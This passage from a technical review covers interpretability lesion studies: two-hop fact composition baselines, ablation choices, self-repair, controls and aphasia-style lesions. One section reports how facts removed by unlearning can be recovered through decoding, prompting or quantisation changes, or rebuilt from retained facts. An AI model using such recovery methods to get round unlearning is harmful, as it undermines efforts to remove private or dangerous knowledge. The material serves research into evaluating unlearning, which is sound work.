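A model that is right 80% of the time on each fact should therefore get about 64% of the composed questions right. A score of 64% after a lesion would not be evidence that the model had lost the ability to combine facts.

Intact models usually score below this product. The small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* answered 19 or 20 of the 20 first hops and all 20 second hops, but only 11 to 14 of the composed questions, depending on the model and the wording. It therefore helps to include a factor c, the share of available pairs that the model manages to join:

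p(two-hop) ≈ c × p₁ × p₂.

For those models, c was between about 0.55 and 0.70. In a lesion study, we can estimate c before the lesion and use it to predict the score afterwards. Suppose an intact model scores 95% on first facts, 98% on second facts and 56% on the composed questions. Then c is 0.56 / (0.95 × 0.98), or about 0.60. If the lesion lowers the single-fact scores to 50% and 96%, the expected composed score is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.96, or about 29%. If the model does score 29%, the lower single-fact scores are enough to explain the drop from 56%. A score of 10% would suggest that the model has also lost some of its ability to compose facts. A score of 50% would mean that the model is using more facts than it can state, or that it never needed the bridge.

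The independence assumption is usually wrong, because a model that can recall one fact about a famous entity tends to recall others. Suppose a model can recall both facts in half of the chains and neither fact in the rest. Each single-fact score is 50%, so the product is 25%, but the model could answer 50% of the composed questions. If it combines only half of the pairs it can recall, it will score exactly 25%, and comparing that score with the baseline won't reveal the failure. Lesions create a similar problem when they damage several facts about France together.

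*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 967 four-step multiple-choice questions, shows that this can matter in practice. GPT-5.4 scored 85.6%, 87.0%, 84.8% and 66.1% on the four steps when tested on each separately, with the answers to earlier steps supplied. The product of these scores is 41.7%. The model scored 49.2% on the full questions without writing out its reasoning, so comparing it with this baseline shows no sign of a composition problem. But across the models tested, accuracy on the full questions was only about 60% when every separate step was right. GPT-5.4 may still have scored above the product because its knowledge of the steps was correlated, or because it guessed some answers correctly from the four options.

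The alternative is to check each chain individually. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) counted a composition failure only if the model had passed two checks on the facts involved. It had to answer correctly and consistently about each fact across several paraphrases, and answer each sub-question correctly in the form that the chain required. The paraphrase check matters because the model failed it on at least one fact in 15 to 44% of the questions that passed the sub-question check.

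With both checks in place, three models with almost the same reliability on single facts (88 to 90%) failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the simplest composed questions. Each failure rate comes from only 17 to 25 questions, and the questions compared two dates instead of passing through a bridge, so the exact figures don't carry over to champagne and Paris. The spread is still wide enough that one model's c shouldn't be used for another.

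Researchers should apply these checks only to the intact model. Applying them again after the lesion would discard every chain whose direct question now fails, and those chains could reveal expression loss. They can instead keep the chains for which the intact model passed every check and the lesioned model still knows the second fact. Suppose there are 100 of these, and direct recall of the first fact now fails for 60. If the model answers the composed question for only 2 of those 60, it shows little sign of using facts it can't state. If it answers 40 of them, those successes need explaining. The remaining 40 of the 100 chains, where direct recall survives, are the ones to examine for composition loss.

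### What intact models can do silently

The baseline c depends on how well the intact model combines facts without writing any intermediate words. This ability varies a great deal, and the reasons for this affect how we should interpret a lesion.

In 2023, Press and colleagues gave the name "compositionality gap" to the shortfall between how well models answer single facts and how well they answer composed questions. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites that work as evidence that making models larger won't close the gap by itself. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts, so no model could have memorised the composed answer, and a correct answer was strong evidence that the model had combined the facts.

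Recent experiments suggest that a model can use a fact in a new multi-step question only if it both knows the fact and has practiced using it as a step. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 single facts about made-up entities and on two-hop questions combining most of them. The model learned all the single facts. It could answer new combinations if their second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training, but stayed near chance if it had seen that fact only on its own.

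In both cases, the lower layers correctly built a representation of the bridge by the fifth of eight layers. The failure arose in the upper layers. On single facts, these layers only had to convert an answer that was already present into an output, which they did with an almost linear operation. On two-hop questions, they had to combine the bridge with the second relation and look up something new. Zhang and colleagues then gave only the upper layers extra training on single facts in this internal form, and performance on the failed combinations improved substantially. In a network that divides the work like this, a lesion in the upper layers could destroy composition while barely affecting direct recall.

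Ordinary language models may not behave like these small ones. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) points out that controlled studies have often trained models only on the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Findings from one kind of training need not hold for the other. But the general pattern also appears in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), where models could correctly name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but mostly could not give "the birthday of X's friend" for people left out of the training examples that combined facts.

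Combining facts can be difficult for a model even when the prompt supplies them all. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and gave them short prompts that stated some people's birth years and said which other people were born in the same year. The best 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% accuracy on the shortest prompts, compared with 33% for random guessing, and lost most of that advantage when the prompts included 500 additional tokens of unrelated text. These models had been pretrained but had not received the later training that commercial models receive.

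A model's failure on the Paris question after a lesion is therefore informative only if the same model answered it correctly before the lesion. Correct answers to the two single-fact questions are not enough.

### Finding the bridge too late

A model can also retrieve the bridge too late to use it. *Hopping Too Late*, a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues, found that models identify the bridge in early layers and begin the second hop only later. By then, the computation may already have passed the layers that could have supplied the second fact. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, moving a representation from a later layer back to an earlier one recovered the right answer for up to 66% of previously failed questions.

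This can mislead lesion studies. Suppose a lesion silences the layers that usually retrieve the champagne fact, and one of the deeper backup sets that Hochman and colleagues found takes over. The model may still produce "France" in time to answer the direct question, but too late to look up the capital. It would then pass the direct question and fail the Paris question, which is the pattern the table gives for composition loss, even though its ability to combine facts is undamaged. No one seems to have tested this sequence directly, but each part of it has some support. In Shi's experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, for example, supplying the bridge helped at layers 2 to 10 and failed at late layers.

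The layer-by-layer account may be too simple. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes composition as a broad recall of related entities in shallow layers, after which deeper attention layers extract one of them. When models could recall each fact on its own but failed the composed question, the final answer was often only weakly present in the shallow layers, and in the deeper ones it sometimes scored no higher than the bridge entity. On this account, a lesion could make "France" outscore "Paris" just by weakening the recall of Paris, without delaying any step.

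### Right answers that skip the bridge

A correct answer to the Paris question can also mislead. Champagne and Paris often appear together in text, so a model might associate them directly, without first identifying France. Such a model would still answer "Paris" after a lesion erased the link between champagne and France, and the researcher would wrongly report expression loss.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues reduced this risk in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also considered answers that a model could guess because they are common, such as "United States" for a question about which country hosted the Olympics. Famous examples are often the easiest to answer by a shortcut. The 20 chains in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique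 and Transferable?* include one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, which a model can complete from the tower's location alone.

A researcher without access to the training data can choose chains in which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. "The capital of the country Vegemite comes from is" should give "Canberra", while a loose association with Australia is more likely to produce "Sydney". The champagne question is harder to fix this way, but the researcher can vary the second hop. If the lesioned model can't produce "France" but still gives both the capital and the national anthem of the country champagne comes from, shortcuts could explain the result only if there were one for each answer. The continent would be a poor choice for the second hop because "Europe" is easy to guess.

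Invented facts avoid memorised shortcuts, but they are less like ordinary knowledge. They are also harder for models to combine, so the model may fail the question even before it is lesioned.

### Letting the model write out the steps

Letting the model write out its reasoning is a useful control because the model can then read the intermediate fact from its own text. If it first writes "Champagne comes from France", it only has to find the capital. This helps the model join facts but doesn't supply missing ones. Gu and colleagues found that written reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points on questions whose separate steps the models could all answer, but made almost no difference (−0.7 points) when the models got three steps wrong. Yu and colleagues found that written reasoning recovered 70 to 75% of the composition failures that remained after their two checks.

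A lesioned model that fails the Paris question without written steps but passes with them therefore probably has composition loss or retrieves the bridge too late. Written steps can't distinguish between these two problems, because both disappear once the model has written "France". Storage loss predicts failure both with and without written steps.

With expression loss, the model might answer "Paris" when it doesn't write out its reasoning but go wrong when it has to write the bridge, for example by writing "Champagne comes from Italy" and continuing to "Rome". Reasoning aloud would then make the model less accurate. Missing knowledge would not easily explain this drop, so it is worth looking for, but a shortcut from champagne to Paris could also produce it if the written error overrides the shortcut.

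We can also control each step separately. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18% of two-hop questions whose parts they had answered correctly. In its tests, the model first gave the bridge, or intermediate answer, then answered the second question with its own bridge inserted, and finally answered the full question presented together with both parts. Another version of the tests supplied the correct intermediate answers instead. In a lesion study, a model that fails with its own bridge but succeeds when given "France" has a problem in the first step. If it still fails, it has a problem further along.

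A test of silent composition also has to turn off any "thinking" that the model does out of the user's sight.

### Edited and unlearned facts as bridges

Researchers who edit or unlearn facts have used two-hop questions to test whether a change extends beyond the wording used to make it. The benchmarks MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024) test what follows from a changed fact. An edit that moves champagne to Italy should change the answer to the Paris question to "Rome". Shi's results show how often this fails. Unlearning should instead make the fact unusable everywhere. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unlearned model that can no longer name Tom Cruise's nationality but may still name the continent of his country.

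To measure such leaks, Qian and colleagues built multi-hop questions from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. They used six logical structures, including simple chains, elimination ("one of these two, but not the first") and reasoning backwards from a conclusion that is false. They tested six unlearning methods on three open models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On the MQuAKE questions, the original models scored 83 to 85% on single facts and 61 to 66% on multi-hop questions. Because the starting points differ, the study reports relative forgetting:

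forgetting = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

Under the product baseline, if unlearning lowers p₁ and leaves p₂ and c unchanged, the composed score falls by the same proportion as the single-fact score, so forgetting by this measure should be equal for both. Less forgetting on the chain than on the single fact suggests that the model can still use the fact as a step, or that it can reach the answer without it. More forgetting on the chain suggests damage to the second fact or to composition.

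The study then tested three methods for recovering the answers that the unlearned models had stopped giving. These methods changed how the model selected words, how the prompt presented the question, or the numerical precision of the weights, without teaching the model the missing fact. The table shows unweighted averages, in percent, over the three models and, for recovery, also over the three methods.

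| Unlearning method | What it does | Forgetting, single fact | Forgetting, chain | Recovery, single fact | Recovery, multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | Trains the model away from the target answers | 40 | 47 | 60 | 65 |
| Negative preference optimisation | Treats the target answers as examples to avoid | 53 | 51 | 51 | 53 |
| Task vector | Subtracts the weight change that learning the targets produces | 63 | 70 | 34 | 40 |
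| PALU | Evens out the likeliest words where a sensitive answer begins | 54 | 42 | 22 | 32 |
| RMU | Disturbs the internal representation of the targets | 30 | 35 | 41 | 44 |
| Attention shifting | Moves attention away from important words in the targets | 26 | 11 | 63 | 59 |

Forgetting was greater on multi-hop questions than on single facts in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and method, and smaller in the other 10. Recovery was more consistent. Multi-hop questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of 54 comparisons, single facts had it in 12, and two were ties. Attention shifting was the main exception.

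However, the averages don't show the large differences between models. For attention shifting on the largest model, recovery of single facts was 91% with one recovery method and zero with the other two.

Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses the direct route to a fact and leaves a deeper network of relations in place. If so, many unlearned facts would reflect access loss, or even expression loss. This conclusion fits the high recovery rates for single facts. The evidence from multi-hop questions is less convincing, because several other explanations could produce the same difference.

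A fact can seem forgotten when it is tested in a multi-hop question, even if the fact itself is unaffected. The original models failed more than a third of these questions, so some of their correct answers were probably only slightly ahead of the nearest rival. A small disturbance could push such an answer below its rival, and another small change could bring it back. Recovery would then be easy because the model had lost very little.

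Guessing is another possible explanation. Many multi-hop answers come from a short list, and one of the examples in the study has "Europe" as its answer. Five independent random guesses among six continents will include the right one about 60% of the time, so a recovery method that counts any success among repeated attempts favours questions with few possible answers. The language model that graded the answers had instructions to accept any response containing the correct answer, so a response that listed several continents could also pass. Repeated attempts can't explain the whole pattern, because the difference also appears with the two recovery methods that allow only one attempt.

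A third possibility is that the model takes a shortcut from the starting entity to the final answer. Some scores also clearly changed for reasons other than forgetting, because they rose after unlearning. With attention shifting, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy increased by 16% on chain questions and by 55% on questions that apply a general rule. Perhaps the procedure changed how the model formatted its answers or how willing it was to commit to one.

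To separate these explanations, a follow-up could test the same facts with both direct and multi-step questions, match the number of plausible answers across the two forms, and include only questions that the original model answered reliably. It should check whether the lesioned model still answers the multi-step question correctly for the specific facts it gets wrong when asked directly, because an average recovery rate doesn't show this.

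### Rebuilding a deleted fact from others

A model may still be able to infer a fact that is gone from its weights. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books. A model that has lost the fact that they are siblings may retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, and can infer from it that they are siblings. Superficial unlearning removes only the target fact, while deep unlearning also breaks every chain of retained facts that would let the model reconstruct it.

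Formally, each fact t gets a confidence u(t), and a supporting path P is a set of facts that together imply the target. Because the inference needs all of them, the confidence of the path is that of its weakest member:

C(P) = min u(t), taken over the facts t in P.

Deep unlearning succeeds if the model's confidence in the target fact and C(P) for every supporting path are all at or below a chosen threshold γ. Suppose a lesion lowers the model's confidence in "champagne comes from France" to 0.05, but the model is still 95% confident that champagne comes from the region around Reims and 90% confident that Reims is in France. The path's confidence is 0.90, far above any sensible threshold, so the unlearning is only superficial.

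The minimum, 0.90, is a cautious choice. It is the highest possible probability that both facts hold together, whatever the correlation between them, and it makes no allowance for the model failing to combine them. The product baseline would give 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. It makes sense to err on the high side when removing private information, but the minimum is too high for predicting what a model will answer without writing out its reasoning.

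After an edit, researchers trace the consequences of the changed fact. In deep unlearning, they instead work backwards from the deleted fact to whatever supports it. Wang and colleagues search for supporting paths using the model's explicit answers and the entities that a J-lens finds in its intermediate layers. A language model then judges which paths imply the target. From these, they select the set of facts whose removal breaks every path with the smallest total penalty, where facts the model is more confident in carry a larger penalty. The search can miss paths, so a successful result applies only to the paths it found. The confidence values come from multiple-choice questions, so they measure recognition and may overstate what the model can recall and use unaided.

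In a lesion study, a model that recovers "France" only when it can write out its steps may have rebuilt the fact through Reims instead of retrieving it, because written reasoning makes that detour easy. This is less likely when the model answers without writing out steps, but still possible. If the written steps mention Reims, they may show which route the model took, but a model can also use a fact without writing it down.

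Asking which country Reims is in serves two purposes. If the lesioned model answers "France", the detour is available, and the model can still produce the word, so a simple inability to say "France" can't explain why it fails on champagne. FaithUn, a 2025 unlearning benchmark, includes 4,671 questions that share an answer with a target fact but are otherwise unrelated to it, alongside 1,714 multi-hop questions, according to Qian and colleagues. It checks whether unlearning one fact leaves unrelated ones intact. In a lesion study, shared-answer questions can show whether the model has lost a fact about champagne or the ability to use a word.

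## Making the lesion and its controls

A badly made lesion can mimic any of the five explanations for a wrong answer. A model may stop answering "France" because the lesion removed the fact, put something misleading in its place, or blocked the word at the output. It may also keep answering "France" because other components compensated for the damage. To guard against these errors, a researcher has to consider what to remove and where, what to put in the gap, and which other lesions to use for comparison.

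### What to remove

The bluntest lesions damage weights. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, multiplied one weight matrix at a time, entry by entry, by a random mask M of ones and zeros:

W′ = W ⊙ M

Each entry of M is 0 with probability s, the severity, and 1 otherwise. A severity of 0.25 deletes about a quarter of the weights, and a severity of 1 deletes all of them. Every prompt passes through the same matrices, so a lesion this broad is unlikely to affect champagne alone.

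A researcher can make a narrower lesion by setting the output of a single attention head to zero, or by silencing a single unit of an MLP block. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt, and setting that number to zero silences the unit. Mixture-of-experts models split each MLP block into many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A single expert is another natural target.

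All of these lesions remove a part of the model. The alternative is to remove a signal, whichever parts produced it. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the residual stream, so that the further the vector h extends in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the dot product h·d measures how much of d there is in h, and

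h′ = h − (h·d)d

is what remains after removing it. Researchers call this projecting out d.

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (4, 3, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then h·d = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 4.8, and

h′ = (4, 3, 2) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.12, −0.84, 2).

The dot product of h′ and d is zero, so h′ has no component along d. The third number stays the same because d's third number is zero. The formula only works if d has length 1. Using (3, 4, 0), which points the same way but hasn't been rescaled, would give (−68, −93, 2) and invalidate the run.

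One common way to find a direction for France is to average the residual stream over prompts about French things, subtract the average over prompts about things from other countries, and rescale the result, d, to length 1. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) built its directions from averages like these, using transcripts of people with and without language disorders. However, d may capture everything that differs between the two sets. If the French prompts mention wine more often, d will partly represent wine, and the lesioned model may fail questions about champagne because it no longer represents champagne as a wine.

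Directions for related concepts can also overlap. If the cosine between two directions is c, projecting out one removes a fraction c² of any signal along the other. *Language Impairment as a Lens* derived a direction for each of two language disorders and found a median cosine between them of 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the model and task. Projecting out either direction would therefore remove about 62 to 81% of a signal along the other. If the directions for France and Italy overlapped that much, a lesion aimed at France would also remove most of the signal along the Italy direction.

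### Where to remove it

The last layers are the easiest place to fake a loss. Leaving out a final rescaling, the model's score for "France" is the dot product of the last vector h with a fixed vector u that belongs to that word. After projecting out d, the score becomes

h′·u = h·u − (h·d)(d·u).

If d points the same way as u, the two terms cancel and the score is zero for every h. The model then can't give "France" a high score in any context, even when the prompt asks it to repeat the word. It may still answer "Paris" to the composed question, because the lesion comes after every step that uses France. This meets the definition of expression loss, but the researcher has produced it directly, much like deleting a word from the vocabulary. We learn nothing from it about how the model gets from a fact to a word.

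To avoid this, a researcher can restrict the lesion to earlier layers or to positions before the last one, or exempt any word the model is already about to output. Asking the lesioned model to repeat "France" shows whether the precaution worked.

A lesion at a single early layer has the opposite weakness, because later blocks can write France back into the residual stream. Projecting out the direction after every block prevents this but brings back the problem at the output. Lesioning a range of layers that stops well before the end is a reasonable compromise. Comparing an early range with a late one shows which part of the forward pass the loss depends on.

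Token positions matter because a lesion can disrupt how a model reads the prompt as well as how it writes the answer. In *Language Impairment as a Lens*, researchers silenced sets of attention heads at every position in both the prompt and the answer, and the answers resembled disordered speech. When they restored the heads' normal activity only while the model read the prompt, 53 of 54 lesions lost their effect, so the harm had mostly happened during reading. A researcher who wants to claim expression loss should run this check, because a model that has misread the question will also give a strange answer.

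A lesion may have no effect because it is too small or too late in the model's layers. In the 1-billion-parameter models that Roll and colleagues tested, lesions beyond about 70% of the model's depth caused almost no language symptoms. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating any single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and clear effects appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once.

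### What to put in the gap

An ablation must replace the activation it removes with some other value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines most of the options in the table.

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | How it can mislead in the champagne test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Zeros | The component may never output zero in normal use |
| Mean | Its average over a set of reference prompts | If all the reference prompts are about French products, the average still contains France |
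| Resample | Its value on another prompt, drawn at random | A prompt about prosecco may insert Italy |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence about prosecco | It also inserts Italy, and it keeps whatever the two prompts share |
| Noise | Its own value plus random noise | Part of the original signal survives |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm on the task | If every answer in the task is "France", the constant may supply it |

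Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. Deletion removes information that later layers need, and only this kind of harm is evidence about what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

Their optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps performance as high as possible, which minimizes spoofing. They tested it on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so for a typical component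 nearly nine-tenths of the apparent damage from zero ablation came from inserting zeros rather than from losing the information.

Mean ablation is gentler than zeroing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats an activation as an average plus a variation that depends on the prompt. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation is useful if the average contains general grammar and the variation contains the fact. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation preserves information that stays constant across the reference prompts, so these prompts should cover many countries.

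Resample ablation uses values that actually occur in the model, which is why *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled choice. It also helps show where wrong answers come from. If the model answers "Italy" with a value from a prosecco prompt and "Japan" with one from a sake prompt, the component carries the country of origin, and the wrong answers come from the donor prompts. If the answer is always vague, spoofing with another country is a less likely explanation.

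No replacement value always does the least damage. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the mean. It therefore makes sense to repeat the main experiment with a second replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does by rerunning its zero-ablation tests with means. If a champagne loss appears only with zeros, the zeros probably caused it.

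Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how zeroing can do more than remove a signal. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of true and false statements, and found one or two MLP units in each that carried more than half of the model's verdict. If such a unit has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing it with v gives a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

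A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values on true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement.

Suppose a unit has the value 5 for "Champagne comes from France" and 1 for "Champagne comes from Italy". Then m = 3, and zeroing the unit on the true statement gives 2 × 3 / (1 − 5) = −1.5. This pushes the unit past its value for the false statement. On the false statement the dose is +1.5, which strengthens the signal for "false". A researcher who thought the lesion had only switched the unit off would see the model reject both statements and might conclude that the model had lost the knowledge of where champagne comes from.

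Projecting out a direction d has the same weakness, because it sets h·d to zero. If h·d averages 3 on prompts about drinks, a milder lesion adds 3d back after the projection. In the numerical example, this gives (2.92, 1.56, 2).

Weight lesions involve a similar choice. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, wanted the damaged experts in a mixture-of-experts model to stay active but lose what they had learned, so they replaced the weights with random values between −a and a. Here a = √(6 / (n_in + n_out)), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. This formula, standard for initializing new networks, keeps the size of their signals stable. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, multiplied weights by random noise because noise degrades a signal gradually. Both lesions also add noise to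 the residual stream, so a wrong answer could mean that the model has lost a fact or that noise has obscured it.

### Damage that other components hide

An answer can also survive a lesion that removed something important. Researchers discovered this in GPT-2 Small with the same kind of Mary-and-John prompts. When they silenced the attention heads that promoted the right name, backup heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* reported similar compensation between layers, which researchers now also call self-repair. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the most systematic earlier study, by Rushing and Nanda in 2024, concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

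Backup heads can compensate for much of a lesion's damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far GPT-2 Small's score for the right name exceeded its score for the competing one. Silencing the three main heads lowered this margin by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. Silencing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from silencing each alone.

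Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out where the compensation comes from. They write the loss that reaches the output as

H = D − R − B − N,

where D is the contribution that the silenced heads used to make. R comes from heads that normally hold the right answer's score down and now do so less, B from changes in all the other heads and MLP blocks, and N from a rescaling before the output. In GPT-2 XL, silencing ten heads triggered 0.97 points of repair, of which R supplied 0.32 and B 0.51.

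The same study found that repair weakens as models grow. After a lesion that cut the right answer's lead by 0.5 points, a model with 410 million parameters recovered the full 0.5, while one with 12 billion parameters was still down about 0.38. But the task was to find a name in the prompt, and recall of stored facts may behave differently, given the backup layers that Hochman and colleagues found.

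Ahmad and colleagues question whether self-repair involves any reaction to damage. In their true/false task, many directions in later layers already opposed the main units before any lesion, and as the main units' signal weakened, the opposition weakened in proportion. Over the range of doses between the true and false values, each direction's contribution E followed a straight line,

E(λ) = b + γλ,

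where b is a constant and a negative γ marks a direction that opposes the main units. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The straight line is good evidence against a backup that switches on only when the main unit fails. But the evidence comes from one kind of question with a one-word answer, and in GPT-2 Small only seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law.

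The kind of repair matters when judging whether knowledge was lost. A component that stops opposing "France" lets whatever signal remains have more effect, without retrieving anything. But if a backup looks up champagne elsewhere in the weights, the model has a second way to reach the fact.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much damage each component's removal does, first in the intact model and then after removing the main components. A backup is a component whose removal does much more damage the second time. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The researchers then removed the main heads while holding the heads they had found at their normal outputs to stop them from compensating, and the right name's lead shrank sharply.

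A champagne study could do the same. If "France" survives the first lesion but disappears once the backups can't compensate, the first lesion did damage something that contributes to the answer. But removing more and more components until the answer disappears proves little, because any model fails once enough of it is removed. Each component added to the lesion therefore needs a matching addition to the control lesion.

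### Controls

The simplest control is a lesion of the same size somewhere else. When the lesion projects out a direction, projecting out a random one instead usually removes too little to match. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, h's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of its length, since √4,096 = 64. If h has length 64 and its France component is 10, projecting out a random direction removes about 1, so this control is almost certain to look harmless. A fairer control subtracts a vector of length 10 in a random direction. A direction for another country is fairer still, because the model uses it for something.

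*Language Impairment as a Lens* shows how a result can mislead without this control. The researchers lesioned heads to make a model's speech resemble a language disorder, then tried to reverse the effect by projecting out the direction for that disorder. The output stopped resembling the disorder for 53 of 54 lesions, but projecting out a random direction did the same for 50 or 51 of them, and 52 of the 53 apparently repaired answers were scrambled text.

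Matching the number of deleted components isn't always enough either. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that targeted lesions did more harm than random lesions that removed the same share of components. However, they had chosen the targets for their importance when the model learned from patients' speech. Such components may matter for many tasks, so the extra harm doesn't prove that the lesion was specific.

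Gong and colleagues used a stricter match. They tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that were closest to the real set in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and shifted the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the known backups (a score of 0.40, no better than chance), so the original result depended on which heads were missing. The equivalent in a champagne study would be a control lesion that lowers overall accuracy as much as the champagne lesion does.

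The questions need controls too. After a lesion aimed at the champagne fact, four comparisons are especially useful:

| Shared with the champagne question | Example | What a failure suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The subject | "Champagne is made from" | Damage to champagne in general |
| The answer | "Reims is in the country of" | Damage to France or to the word "France" |
| The relation | "Sake comes from the country of" | Damage to lookups of origin |
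| None of these | "The chemical symbol for gold is" | General damage |

A lesion that harms one task and spares another produces a dissociation, which may only mean that the harmed task is harder. The researcher can test this by making a second lesion, aimed at sake, and checking whether it abolishes "Japan" while sparing "France". If each lesion harms its own fact and spares the other, the result is a double dissociation, which difficulty alone can't easily explain. It still doesn't prove that the two facts are stored separately. As Roll and colleagues recount, Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small network could produce crossed deficits without separate modules.

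Facts also differ in how easily a lesion changes the model's answer. Suppose the intact model scores "France" 5 points above the next-best answer for the origin of champagne, and "Japan" 1 point above for sake. A lesion that lowers every right answer's lead by 2 points will change the sake answer but not the champagne answer. A researcher who records only the answers will report a selective loss, even though both leads fell equally. Choosing control facts with similar leads in the intact model prevents this, and so does reporting the change in the scores.

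Grading the lesion helps to expose the same error. For a direction, the researcher can use

h′ = h − α(h·d)d

and raise α from 0, which does nothing, to 1, which removes d completely. Going above 1 reverses the direction instead of removing more of it. A specific lesion should have a range of strengths at which champagne has failed and the control questions still work. If all the scores fall together, the damage is probably general.

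Random lesions need to be repeated, because a single mask may happen to hit an important weight. In their study of picture naming, Yang and colleagues ran each combination of layer and noise strength with 50 random seeds.

Finally, the lesioned model must still be able to take the test. It should write fluent sentences and follow simple instructions, such as answering in one word or repeating a word from the prompt. Researchers should run these checks at every lesion strength they report, since a model may pass at one strength and fail at the next.

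### What aphasia tests can measure

Aphasia is the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and ungrammatical, but comprehension is relatively good, so patients may understand far more than they can say. This makes aphasia an obvious model for separating knowledge from expression, and several groups have applied clinical tests to lesioned language models.

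Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions in five models of about 1 billion parameters each, damaging seven types of weight matrix at different depths and severities. They collected 112,426 outputs, or 44,527 after merging repeats of the same prompt under the same lesion. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the texts for 21 symptoms such as unclear meaning, missing function words and repetition. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. MLP lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions did more harm to fluency and word form. Replacing weights with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the zeros caused the difference between MLP and attention lesions.

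The lesioned models did not closely resemble patients. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the patients' and controls' texts. Anomia, or difficulty finding words, appeared in 0.3% of the models' outputs and 22.2% of the human texts. Anomia is the symptom closest to expression loss, but its rarity in the models' outputs isn't good evidence that expression loss is rare. Patients who can't find a word often pause or talk around it, whereas a model that can't produce "France" may fluently write "Italy", and a scorer looking for signs of a struggle would miss it.

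The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues used text versions of four parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test of spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. It compared OLMo, a conventional model, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Scores fell steadily as the researchers damaged up to 2% of the components. In OLMo, lesions aimed at Broca-like and Wernicke-like speech eventually reduced scores to similarly low levels, while in OLMoE the two score curves separated more clearly. Because the combined score measures only the severity of impairment, even separate curves don't show that the two lesions removed different abilities.

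*Language Impairment as a Lens* gives stronger reasons for doubting that the lesions are specific. Its researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two types of aphasia from normal speech and from scrambled machine output. For each model, they ranked attention heads by how much silencing each one alone moved a retelling of Cinderella, or instructions for making a sandwich, towards the target type of aphasia. They then silenced heads in that order until the classifier labelled the output as that type, and restored any heads that didn't need to be silenced. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models.

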